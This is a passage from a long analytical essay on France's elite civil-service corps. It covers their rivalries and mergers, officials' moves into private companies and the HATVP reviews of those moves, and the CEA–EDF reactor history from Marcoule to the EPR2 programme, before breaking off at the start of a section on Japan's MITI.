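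Three theories could explain this durability. Friedberg and Dominique Desjeux studied the Corps des Mines in a 1972 article, which Poirmeur uses. They saw the corps as a network that links ministries that otherwise work in isolation and mediates between the state and industry. An official who needs to know what an oil company will accept can ring a colleague from the corps who works there. On this theory, the state and industry keep appointing mining engineers because the connection is useful to them.

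Ezra Suleiman, in *Elites in French Society* (1978), put more weight on the claim to general competence. If members present themselves as able to run anything, a change in the economy or the state need not make them obsolete, and they can move to wherever power goes. The Ponts engineers' move into town planning is an example.

William Genieys studied fields such as health insurance and defence in *The New Custodians of the State* (2010). He argued that corps membership mattered less than belonging to a small group of officials with long experience of one policy and a shared programme for changing it. Such a group may include members of several corps, and other members of the same corps may have no influence on the policy. Pébereau's group fits this description quite well, except that it worked through the corps and won posts for the corps as a whole.

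The figures for 1981 count against the simplest version of Suleiman's theory, because the Inspection des finances had perhaps the most general competence of any corps and still lost two thirds of its directorates. Poirmeur thinks it suffered because it could not point to an indispensable skill, while the Ponts benefited because nearly every ministry has buildings to manage and needs people who understand them. But the Socialists may simply have been punishing the Inspection because it was Giscard d'Estaing's old corps. The Inspection also strengthened its position in business after the nationalisations of 1982, as Suleiman would expect.

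Researchers could gather better evidence by tracking decisions as well as appointments. If Friedberg and Desjeux are right, the files of an industrial policy should show ministries and companies using corps members as go-betweens, and the corps should lose senior posts where privatisation leaves less to negotiate. If Suleiman is right, members should win posts in newly powerful fields before they have any special knowledge of them. To test Genieys, researchers would need cases where a reform programme conflicted with the interests of its supporters' own corps. If the supporters still pushed it through with allies from other corps, the programme mattered more to them than those interests.

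The theories also partly answer different questions. The way a corps manages careers explains the stability at deputy level more easily than programmes do, since the government's programme had changed completely. But a count of posts reveals little about what the holders did with them. Genieys may well be right about who shapes a policy, even if he underrates what the corps does to get its members into senior posts.

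### Rivals and mergers

The corps compete for the most important directorates because no single corps controls them, and this gives ministers some choice. When the Inspection des finances fell out of favour after 1981, the Cour des comptes more than tripled its number of directors. A corps that performs badly or attaches itself too closely to one party can lose posts to another corps.

This competition is a limited check, however. Competing for appointments gives the corps only an occasional reason to expose each other's mistakes, and Poirmeur notes that common interests soften their conflicts. A minister who replaces a finance inspector with a member of the Cour des comptes has probably chosen another ENA graduate. The corps compete little at deputy level, where each mostly respects the others' territory.

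Mergers have reduced the number of rivals. Dambrine (2011), in *De quel type d'ingénieurs l'État a-t-il besoin de nos jours ?*, counts eleven technical grands corps in 1995 and five in 2011. The telecommunications engineers lost much of their original purpose when the state opened their sector to competition in 1996 and turned its telephone service into a private company, France Télécom. They moved into regulation, where the mining engineers already worked, and the two corps merged in 2009. The new Corps des Mines had 570 members in the administration and planned to recruit about 40% fewer people than the two corps had recruited separately. Together they took 23 Polytechnique students in 2008, so a 40% cut would leave about 14, in line with today's intake from the school. The merged corps soon took over insurance supervision as well.

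The case for keeping such corps was that the state now did less itself and had to supervise others. Canepa and Folz argued that a regulator or buyer must be at least as competent as the firms it deals with. This is a good argument for employing engineers, but a weaker one for giving them lifelong membership of a corps. They also called the corps' contribution to French growth indisputable while admitting that nobody can quantify it. Folz was himself a mining engineer who had later run the car maker Peugeot-Citroën, and Dambrine chaired the federation of the technical corps.

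Dambrine opposed further mergers of the engineering corps but recommended them for the administrative corps. He compared a single engineering corps to a health service that trained one kind of doctor to do dentistry, psychiatry and surgery. There was evidence for this worry. According to Canepa and Folz, when the Ponts absorbed the civil aviation, weather and mapping engineers in 2002, the new common training left those services without managers prepared for their specific work. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the corps's claim that their members can take on almost any senior post.

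The Ponts merged again in 2009, this time with the rural, water and forestry engineers, their old competitors in the countryside. The new corps had about 3,600 members in the public sector, several times more than Canepa and Folz thought anyone could manage individually, but they accepted the merger because environmental policy needed both kinds of knowledge. The merger also ended a rivalry that had given local authorities a choice between two sets of state engineers.

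## Moving from the French state into private companies

Pantouflage is a French official's move from the state into a company. The word is related to *pantoufle* (slipper), slang for the money that graduates of state schools repay if they leave before completing the service they owe. In Japanese amakudari, a ministry places its officials in companies as they retire, but French officials often leave in mid-career and usually choose when to go themselves.

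The corps system makes the move attractive to both sides. The company gains someone who knows how ministries reach decisions, and the official keeps a place in the corps to return to.

### The steps of a departure

Suppose Hugo, the mining engineer, is now 35 and a sub-director for energy in the industry ministry, and a gas company offers him a job. He has already served the eight years his corps requires. Leaving earlier would have cost him little money. Since 2015, every French student at Polytechnique has owed ten years of public service. According to the Cour des comptes, a graduate who joined a state corps and then broke this obligation would have to repay the school at most €22,298. A large company could easily pay this, and employers of École normale supérieure graduates increasingly offer to pay part of their debt. Breaches are rare at Polytechnique, which recorded 67 between 2020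 and 2023.

Instead of resigning, Hugo can take leave for personal reasons, for up to five years at a time and ten years over his career, provided that he returns to public service for at least 18 months in between. Under a 2018 law, officials who work during this leave keep their right to promotion for up to five years. If Hugo is still at the gas company when his leave runs out, he must return or resign, and resigning ends his membership of the corps.

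The Inspection des finances told the Cour des comptes that the compulsory return was a "major irritant" and could lead more people to resign. Large companies usually promote managers through a series of four-year posts, and a manager who leaves for 18 months may miss a promotion. The foreign ministry said that 18 months was too short for a normal diplomatic posting.

Hugo also has to consider the criminal law. Article 432-13 of the penal code forbids officials to work for, advise or invest in a company if they have had certain dealings with it in the previous three years. These include supervising the company, signing or advising on a contract with it, and proposing or advising on an official decision about its operations. The ban also covers any company that has at least 30% of its capital in common with the first. If Hugo advised on a pipeline operator's licence, he can't join the operator's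 parent company either. The maximum penalty is three years in prison and a fine of €200,000.

Criminal courts interpret this offence broadly, so having given a formal opinion on someone else's decision can be enough. But convictions are extremely rare, and for most officials the practical obstacle is the review before they leave.

The Haute Autorité pour la transparence de la vie publique (HATVP), an independent authority that a law of 2013 created, took over the most sensitive reviews in February 2020. An official in a junior post needs only the ministry's approval, but Hugo's post is one of the roughly 15,000 that the HATVP covers. His ministry has 15 days to send it the file, and the HATVP then has two months to answer. If it does not answer, Hugo can go. It looks at every public post he has held in the past three years and considers both the risk of a criminal offence and the risk that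 his move would cast doubt on the independence of his old department. It can give three answers:

- **Compatible:** Hugo can take the job.
- **Compatible with conditions:** he can take it, but he usually has to avoid approaching his former colleagues on the company's behalf for three years.
- **Incompatible:** he cannot take the job.

The ministry must follow a refusal and apply any conditions, though it can make the conditions stricter. Hugo has to ask again if he changes jobs in the private sector within three years.

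### What the HATVP allows

The HATVP's decisions depend on what the official did in office. In 2021 it refused to let the head of a large port join a logistics company, because he had taken part in decisions to sell the company a plot of the port's land. In 2022 it refused to let a city's chief administrator join a group of private clinics. The city council had voted several times on a clinic that the group wanted to open, and one of the administrator's deputies had approved the drafts. But it let a ministerial adviser on transport join a company that had received subsidies, because she had taken no part in awarding them.

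Many cases fall between these. In the HATVP's *Délibération n° 2025-365 du 12 novembre 2025* (2025), a project manager at a public transport authority wanted to join an association that manages transport data. One of its members was a company with a contract to modernise the authority's passenger information system. The HATVP found no criminal risk but attached ethical conditions.

The Cour des comptes published the HATVP's opinions on officials leaving for the private sector:

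| Opinion | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 21 | 41 | 43 | 31 |
| Compatible with conditions | 74 | 98 | 227 | 182 |
| Incompatible | 13 | 14 | 17 | 15 |
| Share incompatible | 12% | 9% | 6% | 7% |

The share of refusals fell because the number of cases rose while the number of refusals hardly changed. The additional cases came mainly from ministers' staff, who leave in large numbers around elections, so the HATVP did not necessarily become more lenient. The figures also leave out anyone who dropped a planned move after talking to an ethics adviser. The Cour des comptes thinks this happens regularly, particularly among officials who supervise a whole industry and have dealt with most of its companies, but nobody has counted these cases.

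The HATVP now usually approves moves subject to conditions. In 2023, 77% of its opinions set conditions, counting all the moves it reviewed, including those into government. The Cour des comptes gives this figure once as a share of all opinions and once as a share of favourable ones, but refusals are so few that the difference is small.

The system therefore depends on people respecting the conditions, and the state seldom finds out whether they do. Ministries have no power to investigate former staff. At the HATVP, one official coordinates the follow-up along with other work, and in 2023 the authority checked a little over 40 files. It had imposed conditions on 507 departing officials in the previous three years, which is how long most conditions last, so it checked at most about 8% of them. The conditions are hardest to enforce for officials who become consultants, because nobody knows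 who their clients will be when they leave.

Even a proven breach may have few consequences. The HATVP can report it to the official's former employer, which can start disciplinary proceedings or withhold up to 20% of a pension for three years. These penalties apply only to breaches of HATVP opinions. If a ministry reviewed the move and set the conditions itself, it can do little beyond informing the public prosecutor. In January 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down another penalty, a three-year ban on rehiring contract staff, because it applied automatically. In 2022 and 2023 the HATVP referred five cases to prosecutors.

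The Cour des comptes recommended that the HATVP check compliance with conditions systematically, starting with the most important cases. It also wanted all departing officials to sign an undertaking, as mining engineers already do. But it opposed general checks by ministries, partly because officials would probably report any former colleague who blatantly lobbied them. That expectation is optimistic in a small corps whose members have known each other since their early twenties and may want a similar job themselves.

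More checks would also need more staff. The HATVP received a record number of requests in 2024 because France had three new governments and ministers' staff kept changing. Its activity report for 2025 describes another busy year for the same reason, when it also had a tight budget and a new register of foreign influence to run. The report also shows the authority's close ties to the corps. Half of the twelve members who sit with its president come from the highest courts, including the Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes. The president, Jean Maïa, is a member of the Conseil d'État and once served in a finance minister's cabinet. Another member is a finance inspector who has held management posts in the private sector. The Conseil d'État also hears appeals against the HATVP's opinions. The corps therefore have a considerable say in judging their own members, although there is no evidence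 that these people favour their colleagues, and they understand the posts better than most outsiders would.

### How many leave

At the start of 2024, 29% of the mining engineers (264 of 913) and 27% of the members of the Inspection des finances (49 of 184) worked in the private sector. The Cour des comptes puts the average across the senior corps at about 10%. Excluding the nearly 3,000 hospital directors, of whom 2% were in the private sector, would raise that average to about 13%. The share was 12% in the Ponts and about 7% in both the Conseil d'État and the Cour des comptes.

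These figures probably leave out people who have resigned, because the table counts only current members of each corps. If, for example, another 100 former mining engineers had resigned and were working in companies, the share among present and former members would be 36% instead of 29%. The official figures are therefore best read as the share of members who have left and can still come back.

Few people leave in any one year. Nineteen mining engineers and six finance inspectors moved to the private sector in 2023, but the total working there is high because many stay for years. About 45% of the mining engineers who have worked in the private sector later returned to the public sector. The Cour des comptes thinks the right to rejoin the corps helps explain why corps members are more willing than other senior officials to take private-sector jobs.

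Moves into companies are less common among ENA graduates as a whole. The Cour des comptes quotes a survey of people who graduated between 1985 and 2009, in which 70% had never worked in a company, 22% had done so but then continued their careers in the administration, and 8% had left the state for good. The 22% includes people who went to state-owned companies, so the share who had worked in the private sector and returned is smaller.

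In *Les dirigeants français du CAC 40* (2010), François-Xavier Dudouet and Hervé Joly studied the executives of the forty large companies in the main Paris share index. Nearly half came from three schools: Polytechnique, ENA and the business school HEC. Dudouet and Joly explained access to these jobs by a combination of elite schooling and time spent working for the state. The school figures alone are weak evidence of pantouflage, because about 90% of Polytechnique students never join a technical corps, and a graduate who heads a company may have spent a whole career in industry.

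In *Le pantouflage des énarques* (2010), Bouzidi, Gary-Bobo and colleagues studied which ENA graduates left the state for private companies. Members of the Inspection des finances were especially likely to leave. They had also ranked near the top of their class, and their work brought them into contact with banks and large companies, so it is hard to say how much the corps itself contributed.

Money is an obvious motive. In 2023 the best-paid 1% of private employees earned more than €9,600 a month after contributions, compared with more than €6,720 for the best-paid 1% in the public service. The Cour des comptes found that the gap widens with age and seniority. Another motive, according to the Cour, is that many officials reach their most senior post at about 40 and see few further prospects in the state.

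### What former officials do in companies

The best studies of the effects of these moves concern what happens after officials become company heads. In *Social Networks in the Boardroom* (2013), Francis Kramarz and David Thesmar matched data on chief executives and outside directors with data on their companies, which were listed on the Paris stock exchange between 1992 and 2003. They wanted to see whether executives sat on boards with directors from their own network, such as former senior civil servants or graduates of the same school.

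Kramarz and Thesmar found a strong link between the chief executive's network and the directors', and it was strongest for former civil servants. They found this after allowing for differences in ability among directors and for each company's lasting preferences. Without the second adjustment, a simple count could mislead, because a company might always prefer Polytechnique graduates, whoever runs it.

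They also found signs that these boards supervised their chief executives less well. Chief executives who had been civil servants were less likely to lose their jobs when their companies performed badly, and their acquisitions created less value. These executives also sat on more boards, and the more seats they held, the worse their own companies did. The result on board membership is the most convincing because it compares similar cases. The results on performance are harder to interpret, since former officials often ran formerly state-owned companies, which may have had problems that no chief executive could quickly solve.

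Kramarz and Thesmar then worked with Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar on *The Cost of Political Connections* (2018), which examines whether well-connected chief executives help politicians. Former civil servants ran companies that held more than half of the assets on the French stock market. Many of these companies had plants in dozens of towns, so the researchers could compare jobs in towns with close elections to jobs in towns with safe ones.

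Suppose, in an invented example, that in an election year connected executives increase jobs by 2% in contested towns and 0.5% in safe ones, while other executives increase them by 1% and 0.5%. The gap between contested and safe towns is 1.5 points at connected companies and 0.5 points at the others, where it may exist because local politicians spend more in contested towns. The one-point difference between those gaps is the estimated effect of the executives' connections. A comparison with years without elections helps to rule out the possibility that connected companies were growing faster in contested towns anyway.

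The data showed that connected chief executives created more jobs and plants in contested areas around elections, which would help incumbents. The researchers found little evidence that their companies received more subsidies or tax relief in return. Shareholders therefore seem to have borne the cost of the favour, though a company could have gained in ways that are harder to measure, such as lighter regulation or a minister's support abroad.

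### Capture or useful knowledge

Critics fear capture, meaning that officials come to serve the companies they are supposed to regulate, for example because they hope to work there. In 2018 Senator Pierre-Yves Collombat argued a strong version of this in a personal report for a Senate inquiry into the senior civil service. In his account, movement back and forth between the state and companies had merged senior officials, politicians and business leaders into a single group with a shared outlook. Because its members already agreed on what the state should do, he argued, they did not need to do each other favours.

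If Collombat is right, the HATVP's reviews miss the main problem. They can identify an official who signed a contract with a future employer, but not one who spent ten years easing the rules for every bank without handling any particular bank's file. His claim is hard to test, however, because officials and executives who went to the same schools might think alike even if nobody ever moved between government and business.

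The Observatoire des multinationales, a French group that monitors large companies, also warns of private capture of the state. Its sample has 528 people who moved in either direction between January 2022 and January 2025. The sample is useful evidence of who moves and where they go, but it can't show whether these people made different decisions from officials who stayed, because it includes only people who moved.

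The opposing argument is that time in industry makes regulators more competent, which extends Canepa and Folz's case for competent regulators. An engineer who has worked for an electricity company knows what a reactor or a network costs and can tell when a company is exaggerating. The state might also fail to recruit such people if it offered them forty years on public pay with no chance to leave. On this view, the 45% of mining engineers who come back bring valuable experience.

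The state could get some of this knowledge in other ways. Since 2017 the armaments engineers have placed about ten members a year outside their directorate, often in industry, for two or three years, and they report that those who go learn things they could not have learned there. The state can also hire from outside, but only 232 contract staff held senior state posts at the end of 2024, or 4% of the total, according to the Cour des comptes' *Montée en puissance des agents contractuels dans la fonction publique* (2026). Ministries have barely tried outside hiring for senior posts, so they can't yet say that pantouflage is the only way to obtain the skills. Hiring outsiders also creates conflicts of interest, because many of them will want to return to the industry they came from.

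The hope of a private job could even make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about false accounts. Those who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, as if to show future employers how good they were, though there were some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington. A French official negotiating with one large energy company is in a different position, because that company may be the only likely employer and would gain little from hiring someone who had been hard on it.

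The French evidence only partly supports the capture argument. It shows that former officials bring their networks into companies, that these networks probably weaken board supervision, and that connected executives help politicians at election time. It does not show that officials favoured companies before joining them, which is the argument's main claim. The skills argument is no better supported, because nobody has measured whether officials who return from industry regulate it more effectively.

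Researchers could test the charge by comparing how officials who later left and colleagues who stayed handled similar files. The HATVP already collects much of the information they would need, since every request must describe the official's dealings with the future employer. But it published only a quarter of its opinions in 2023. To protect the officials concerned, it rarely publishes refusals, which are the cases in which an official's past decisions came closest to the interests of the company that wanted to hire them.

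## How French engineers built national goals into nuclear reactors

State engineers influenced French policy through the machines they designed as well as the posts they held, and nuclear power is the best-documented example. In *The Radiance of France* (1998), the historian Gabrielle Hecht uses "technopolitics" to mean designing or using technology to carry out political goals. She focuses on the rivalry in the 1950s and 1960s between the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state's atomic energy commission, and Électricité de France (EDF), the nationalised electricity company. According to the Books & Culture review, she calls the CEA's people, practices and reactors a "nationalist" regime and EDF's a "nationalized" one. The CEA's leaders wanted French independence, including the means to make a bomb, while EDF's engineers wanted cheap electricity from a public company.

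### The plan that parliament approved in 1952

In *Political Designs*, Hecht (2019) followed two reactors from the first committee meetings to the finished machines. The CEA, founded in 1945, had unusual freedom because it answered to no particular ministry and was not subject to the normal financial controls. EDF, founded a year later, answered to the finance and industry ministries. Corps engineers held most of the top posts in both. Those at the CEA tended to come from the Mines and those at EDF from the Ponts, which worsened the quarrels between the two institutions.

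In 1951 the CEA's steering committee had to choose a type for its first large reactors. Félix Gaillard, the junior minister responsible, advised it to plan on a large scale because he expected parliament to accept a 20-billion-franc plan for industrial energy more readily than a 3-billion-franc plan for research. The committee chose natural uranium as the fuel because France had plenty of it and no plant to enrich it. Such a reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that the chain reaction continues. The committee chose graphite, which French industry already made, over heavy water, which it considered expensive.

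One engineer told Hecht that another reason was political. Many of the heavy-water specialists were Communists, and some committee members wanted to keep them away from material that might go into a bomb. This claim is hard to check because Hecht interviewed about seventy engineers but could not attribute particular statements to them by name.

Reactors of this type produce plutonium as well as heat. The committee set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium within five years, officially to fuel reactors in the distant future, though according to Hecht almost every member was thinking of its military use. Parliament approved the plan in July 1952 with very little debate, and Gaillard did not mention that the reactors could make weapons-grade plutonium. Communist deputies proposed a clause committing France to peaceful uses, but the other deputies saw this as propaganda and shelved it, so parliament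 never discussed the military side of the plan.

### G2 and EDF1

Natural uranium is mostly uranium-238, with a little uranium-235. When an atom of uranium-235 splits, it gives off heat and neutrons. An atom of uranium-238 that captures one of these neutrons turns into plutonium-239, which can fuel a bomb. If the fuel stays in the reactor for long, other forms of plutonium build up and can make a bomb explode unpredictably. An engineer who wants plutonium for a bomb therefore takes the fuel out early, while one who wants electricity leaves it in to extract as much heat as possible.

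The CEA's engineers worked out the best time to remove the fuel from G2, the second reactor at Marcoule on the Rhône. They wanted each tonne of uranium to release 500 megawatt-days of heat. G2 contained 100 tonnes and ran at 200 megawatts, or 2 megawatts per tonne, so the fuel had to come out after 250 days. Stopping the reactor to empty its 1,200 channels, each with up to 28 fuel rods, would have taken too long. The manufacturer therefore built a loading machine, encased in 56 tonnes of metal and concrete, that could change the fuel while the reactor was running.

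EDF attached a 25-megawatt generating plant to G2, but the CEA set the temperature and pressure of the gas to suit plutonium production. For its first reactor, EDF1 at Chinon on the Loire, EDF rejected the CEA's draft design and changed almost everything except the uranium, the graphite and the carbon dioxide coolant.

| Choice | G2 (CEA) | EDF1 (EDF) | What the choices favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
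| Changing fuel | While running | Only when stopped | Plutonium at G2; simpler, cheaper machinery at EDF1 |
| Gas pressure | 15 bar | 25 bar | Fast construction at G2; less electricity spent on blowers at EDF1 |
| Fuel channels | Horizontal | Vertical | In vertical channels the hot gas rises by itself, which saves power |
| Pressure vessel | Prestressed concrete | Steel | A French speciality at G2; hotter gas at EDF1 |
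| Heat exchangers | Outside the reactor building | Next to the core | Short pipes at EDF1 lost less heat |
| Coordinator | A private manufacturer | EDF itself | Strong private firms at G2; public control of know-how at EDF1 |

Both teams also awarded contracts with political goals in mind. Pierre Guillaumat, the mining engineer who ran the CEA from 1951, chose the most advanced company for each part of the G2 reactor regardless of cost, because he wanted French firms that could later export the technology. EDF's team split the EDF1 reactor into lots and invited bids, so that the nationalised utility would learn how to build reactors and private firms would supply only the parts.

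Works in Progress reports that EDF1 produced only about 40% of the electricity it was capable of, and attributes this to deliberate throttling to make plutonium. Hecht's evidence suggests otherwise. EDF1 had to stop to change its fuel, which made it badly suited to producing weapons-grade plutonium, and EDF's engineers knew this would limit what the CEA could ask of it. Hecht also reports that the steel containment vessel cracked, and that the repairs were very expensive and caused long delays.

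A more serious difficulty for Hecht is that by the mid-1960s EDF had adopted concrete vessels and continuous loading for its own reactors, having found that they also suited electricity production. Some of the differences in the table must therefore have come from guesswork or a wish to differ from the CEA, not from the goal of cheap electricity. Her strongest evidence is the fuel cycle at G2, because the 250-day limit makes sense only if the goal was to produce plutonium.

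### How a design can settle a political question

Late in 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, met Guillaumat and several ministers to discuss a bomb. He later recalled asking which parts of the research were military and which had economic value. The experts told him that nobody could separate the two for another three years. He saw no reason to stop research that might help the economy, so he let it continue and made no decision about a bomb. His government fell two months later.

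Mendès France was in the position Weber described, because only the people whose work he was judging could tell him whether the civilian and military programmes could be separated. Their answer was true of the reactors the CEA had designed, but another design would have allowed a different answer.

Meanwhile the CEA was making a bomb much easier to build. It had built its first Marcoule reactor and a plant to extract the plutonium in less than five years. Gaillard, by then prime minister, signed the order for a bomb in April 1958, and France exploded one on 13 February 1960. If the CEA had started only when he signed, it would probably have had no plutonium before about 1963. Hecht accepts that the designs did not compel any government to build a bomb. But deciding against one in 1958 meant giving up an almost finished programme, whereas in 1952 it would only have meant choosing another reactor.

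Parliament could have stopped this by refusing to fund it, but it would have needed to know which technical details mattered. A deputy who read in 1955 that G2's fuel would stay in the core for 250 days had no reason to think that number reflected a military decision unless an expert explained it.

### The switch to American reactors

In the 1960s American companies began selling light-water reactors, which need enriched uranium and use ordinary water both to slow neutrons and to carry away heat. EDF's managers came to think light-water reactors would be cheaper, while the CEA defended gas-graphite as a French technology that did not depend on American fuel.

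Official policy tied EDF to natural uranium, but EDF found a way to learn light-water technology. According to a speaker at the École de Paris du management, from the industrial group that created the reactor builder Framatome, EDF took part in two light-water power stations on the Belgian border, at Chooz and Tihange. Framatome held a licence from the American company Westinghouse. EDF was preparing an option before any government had chosen it, much as the CEA had done at Marcoule.

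Charles de Gaulle, who favoured the French gas-graphite design, resigned as president in April 1969. In November, the government of his successor, Georges Pompidou, decided against using the design in new power stations. *Le rôle du Corps des Mines dans la politique industrielle française* (Stoffaës, 2011) dates the choice of light water to 1967 and the end of gas-graphite to 1968. The dates probably differ because the government changed course in stages. According to a Sénat report of 1970–71, the government also amended the CEA's founding text by decree and appointed new leaders. The new administrator general, André Giraud, was another mining engineer.

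The CEA had more scientific prestige than EDF and better connections to the Gaullists, but it still lost. Ministers could overrule its engineers because rival engineers, who also had long experience of reactors, disagreed with them. Once the CEA accepted light-water reactors, ministers no longer received competing advice on the main question.

### PEON and the Messmer plan

The government got most of its official advice on nuclear electricity from the PEON commission, which it created in April 1955. According to Hecht, the first members included Guillaumat, the scientist Francis Perrin and the engineer Pierre Taranger from the CEA, and three senior managers from EDF. They first reviewed, and approved, a reactor plan that engineers from the same two bodies had written. By the early 1970s officials from the economic ministries and executives from equipment manufacturers also had seats. PEON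 could not order a reactor, but its members ran the organisations that would build the reactors, so there was little difference between its advice and a decision.

*Nuclear energy conversion*, a notice in the technical press, records that a PEON report issued in May, almost certainly in 1973, recommended a large increase in nuclear capacity. The government published only the conclusions. War broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months. Oil then supplied about two thirds of France's energy, and France imported nearly all of it.

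On 6 March 1974, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced on television that EDF would start building thirteen large reactors within two years. More orders followed each year for the rest of the decade. Parliament did not vote on the plan. EDF paid for its power stations from revenue and loans, so it needed ministers' approval but not a law.

Parliament had some knowledge of the subject. A Sénat budget opinion of 1969–70 spent about ten pages on the choice between reactor types. In 1974–75 the Sénat's economic committee studied the nuclear question as fully as it could and asked for more prospecting for uranium in France. Senators could therefore obtain facts and give opinions, but they had no formal occasion to refuse the programme. In Bovens's terms, they were a forum that could ask questions but not impose consequences.

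### Did politicians and oil prices decide?

Critics of histories like Hecht's can object that engineers only carried out what politicians and events required. Gaillard pushed the 1952 plan and later ordered the bomb. Pompidou's government chose light-water reactors despite the CEA's resistance. Messmer acted in an emergency that no engineer had caused, and he faced little organised opposition in the main parties. Ministers are still responsible for their decisions when they follow expert advice.

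The rise in oil prices explains the timing of the Messmer plan well, but not its content. Italy and Denmark depended on imported oil at least as much as France, yet Italy completed only a handful of reactors, and Denmark built none and turned mainly to coal. France had a single national electricity company, a manufacturer with a licence for a proven design, and a commission that had recommended expanding nuclear power before the price rose. When ministers needed a large programme within weeks, a nuclear one was ready, and no comparable body had prepared a plan based on coal, gas or saving energy.

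The engineers therefore had the most influence over which options existed and how quickly each could start. They had less influence over the final choice, at least while the CEA and EDF disagreed. The bomb fits this account less well, because the governments of the 1950s kept avoiding a decision, and in the meantime Guillaumat and his colleagues made military policy themselves.

### What the programme delivered

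EDF built 58 light-water reactors between the early 1970s and the end of the century. In 2018 all were still running, at 19 sites, and produced about 75% of France's electricity, according to the Assemblée nationale (2018). EDF closed the two oldest in 2020 and has added one since. Nuclear power's share of France's electricity has fallen to about two thirds, still the highest of any country.

The EDF group, which also has plants abroad, reports that it emitted 26.5 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2025. A modern gas-fired power station emits more than ten times as much per kilowatt-hour. This is a very large benefit of the nuclear programme, but the government's aim in 1974 was to replace imported oil, and climate change played no part in the decision.

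Building so many similar reactors also reduced reliability. In 2022, when the war in Ukraine had already made gas scarce, EDF had to shut down a dozen of them to check their safety-system pipes for cracks, and its nuclear output fell to the lowest level in about thirty years.

Researchers disagree about whether the programme was cheap. Arnulf Grubler argued in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) that the real cost of building a kilowatt of capacity more than tripled between the first reactors and the last. He called this negative learning, since experience is supposed to make a technology cheaper. He blamed the move to larger and more complicated reactors, including the engineers' effort to replace the American design with a French one. France had a single buyer, a standard design and strong state support, so his result suggested that other countries were unlikely to do better.

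However, Grubler did not have the cost of each reactor, so he estimated it from EDF's total yearly investment and the construction dates. If EDF spent 12 billion francs in a year when it was finishing eight small reactors and starting two large ones, the estimated cost of the large ones depends heavily on how one divides the money.

In 2012 the Cour des comptes published construction costs that EDF had given it for an audit. In 2010 prices, they rose from €1,070 per kilowatt at Fessenheim, the first plant, to €2,060 at Chooz, where EDF built the first two reactors of its last and largest model. Using these figures, Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque found in *Revisiting the Cost Escalation Curse of Nuclear Power* (2015) that Grubler had overestimated the increase. Costs rose when EDF moved to a larger model and tended to fall as it built more of the same one. The next two reactors of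 the last model, at Civaux, cost about €1,370 per kilowatt, a third less than those at Chooz. In a 2015 article in *Energy Policy*, Michel Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel compared French and American reactors and found that costs fell when the same company built the same model again, and that innovation tended to raise them.

The audited figures are more reliable than Grubler's estimates, but they still show the cost per kilowatt almost doubling from the first plant to Chooz. They also show more clearly that EDF saved money by repeating a design and lost some of that saving each time its engineers switched to a larger or more French one.

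### Nuclear decisions in 2026

Parliament has gained a larger role since the Messmer plan. It passed a law on radioactive waste in 1991 and made the safety authority independent in 2006. In 2015 it voted to cut nuclear power's share of electricity to 50% by 2025, a date it later moved to 2035. In 2023 it dropped the target and made it easier to build reactors next to existing ones.

President Macron had already announced six new reactors in February 2022, with an option for eight more. A speaker told an Assemblée nationale inquiry in early 2023 that the president's Nuclear Policy Council was taking some of the decisions outside parliament, and that the important choices would be made before the inquiry reported. According to the Assemblée nationale's record of the committee debate, an opponent of the 2023 bill called Macron the heir of Messmer. The comparison is only partly fair, because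 deputies could have rejected the 2023 bill, whereas Messmer never gave deputies a bill to vote on.

The new model, the EPR2, is a simplified version of the reactor at Flamanville in Normandy. EDF started building Flamanville 3 in 2007 and connected it to the grid in December 2024, twelve years late. The Cour des comptes puts its final cost at €23.7 billion, against an initial estimate of €3.3 billion. Inflation and interest explain part of the difference, but most of it is a real overrun.

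EDF estimates that the six EPR2 reactors will cost €72.8 billion in 2020 prices and plans to start the first, at Penly on the Channel coast, in 2038. The estimate has risen by 41% from €51.7 billion when Macron announced the programme, before construction of the reactors has begun. The current figure is about €7,300 per kilowatt, roughly three times the cost of Chooz after adjusting for inflation. EDF hopes to save money by building three identical pairs, an approach consistent with the findings of the studies of the old fleet.

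In November 2026 the Cour des comptes warned that financing for the EPR2 reactors was about €20 billion short (*EPR2 : 20 Md€ manquants selon la Cour des comptes*, 2026). It calculated that EDF could manage without further public money only if wholesale electricity prices stayed above €70 per megawatt-hour for thirty years. At the time, prices for delivery between 2028 and 2032 were between €50 and €60.

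EDF has not made its final investment decision, which it expects by the end of 2026. It first needs the European Commission to approve French state aid, which includes a subsidised loan for up to 60% of the construction cost and a forty-year price guarantee. The Commission opened an in-depth inquiry on 31 March 2026, and according to *72,8 milliards d'euros : Bruxelles pose ses conditions au nucléaire français* (2026), it wants EDF's competitors to have access to some of the new reactors' output. Révolution Énergétique's *Nouveaux réacteurs nucléaires EPR* reports that France and the Commission still had no agreement in November 2026.

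Work is going ahead anyway. EDF's board set a budget of €2.7 billion for the programme in 2026, and in August EDF received permission to prepare the site for two reactors at Gravelines, according to Euronews' *EDF authorised to prepare site for two new nuclear reactors* (2026). Batiweb's *EPR2 : EDF négocie un contrat de génie civil de 14 Md€* describes talks on a civil engineering contract worth about €14 billion. Each of these steps raises the cost of saying no, as the work at Marcoule did. This time, though, the purpose and the estimates are public, and auditors and a foreign regulator are challenging them before the main decision.

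Parliament also changed who checks the engineers' work. France used to have a safety authority that made the decisions and a separate institute, the IRSN, that gave it technical advice. The National Assembly rejected a merger of the two in 2023, but parliament approved it in 2024, and the new body, the ASNR, started work on 1 January 2025. The government argued that a single organisation would deal with the new reactors faster. The Assemblée nationale's record shows that a deputy who opposed the bill said in committee that staff did not want the reform. Critics feared that the experts would find it harder to publicly contradict the decision-makers once both worked for the same body. The ASNR has promised to keep publishing its experts' opinions, and the EPR2 reactors will be the first large test of whether those opinions remain as frank as the IRSN's.

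## How Japanese ministries guided industry and placed their retired officials

French engineers could design reactors to serve national goals because public bodies ordered the reactors. Japan's steelmakers, oil refiners and shipping lines were private, so officials at the Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) influenced them largely through administrative guidance, which meant requests to cut output, postpone building a factory or merge with a rival. These requests had no legal force, but firms had reasons to follow them.

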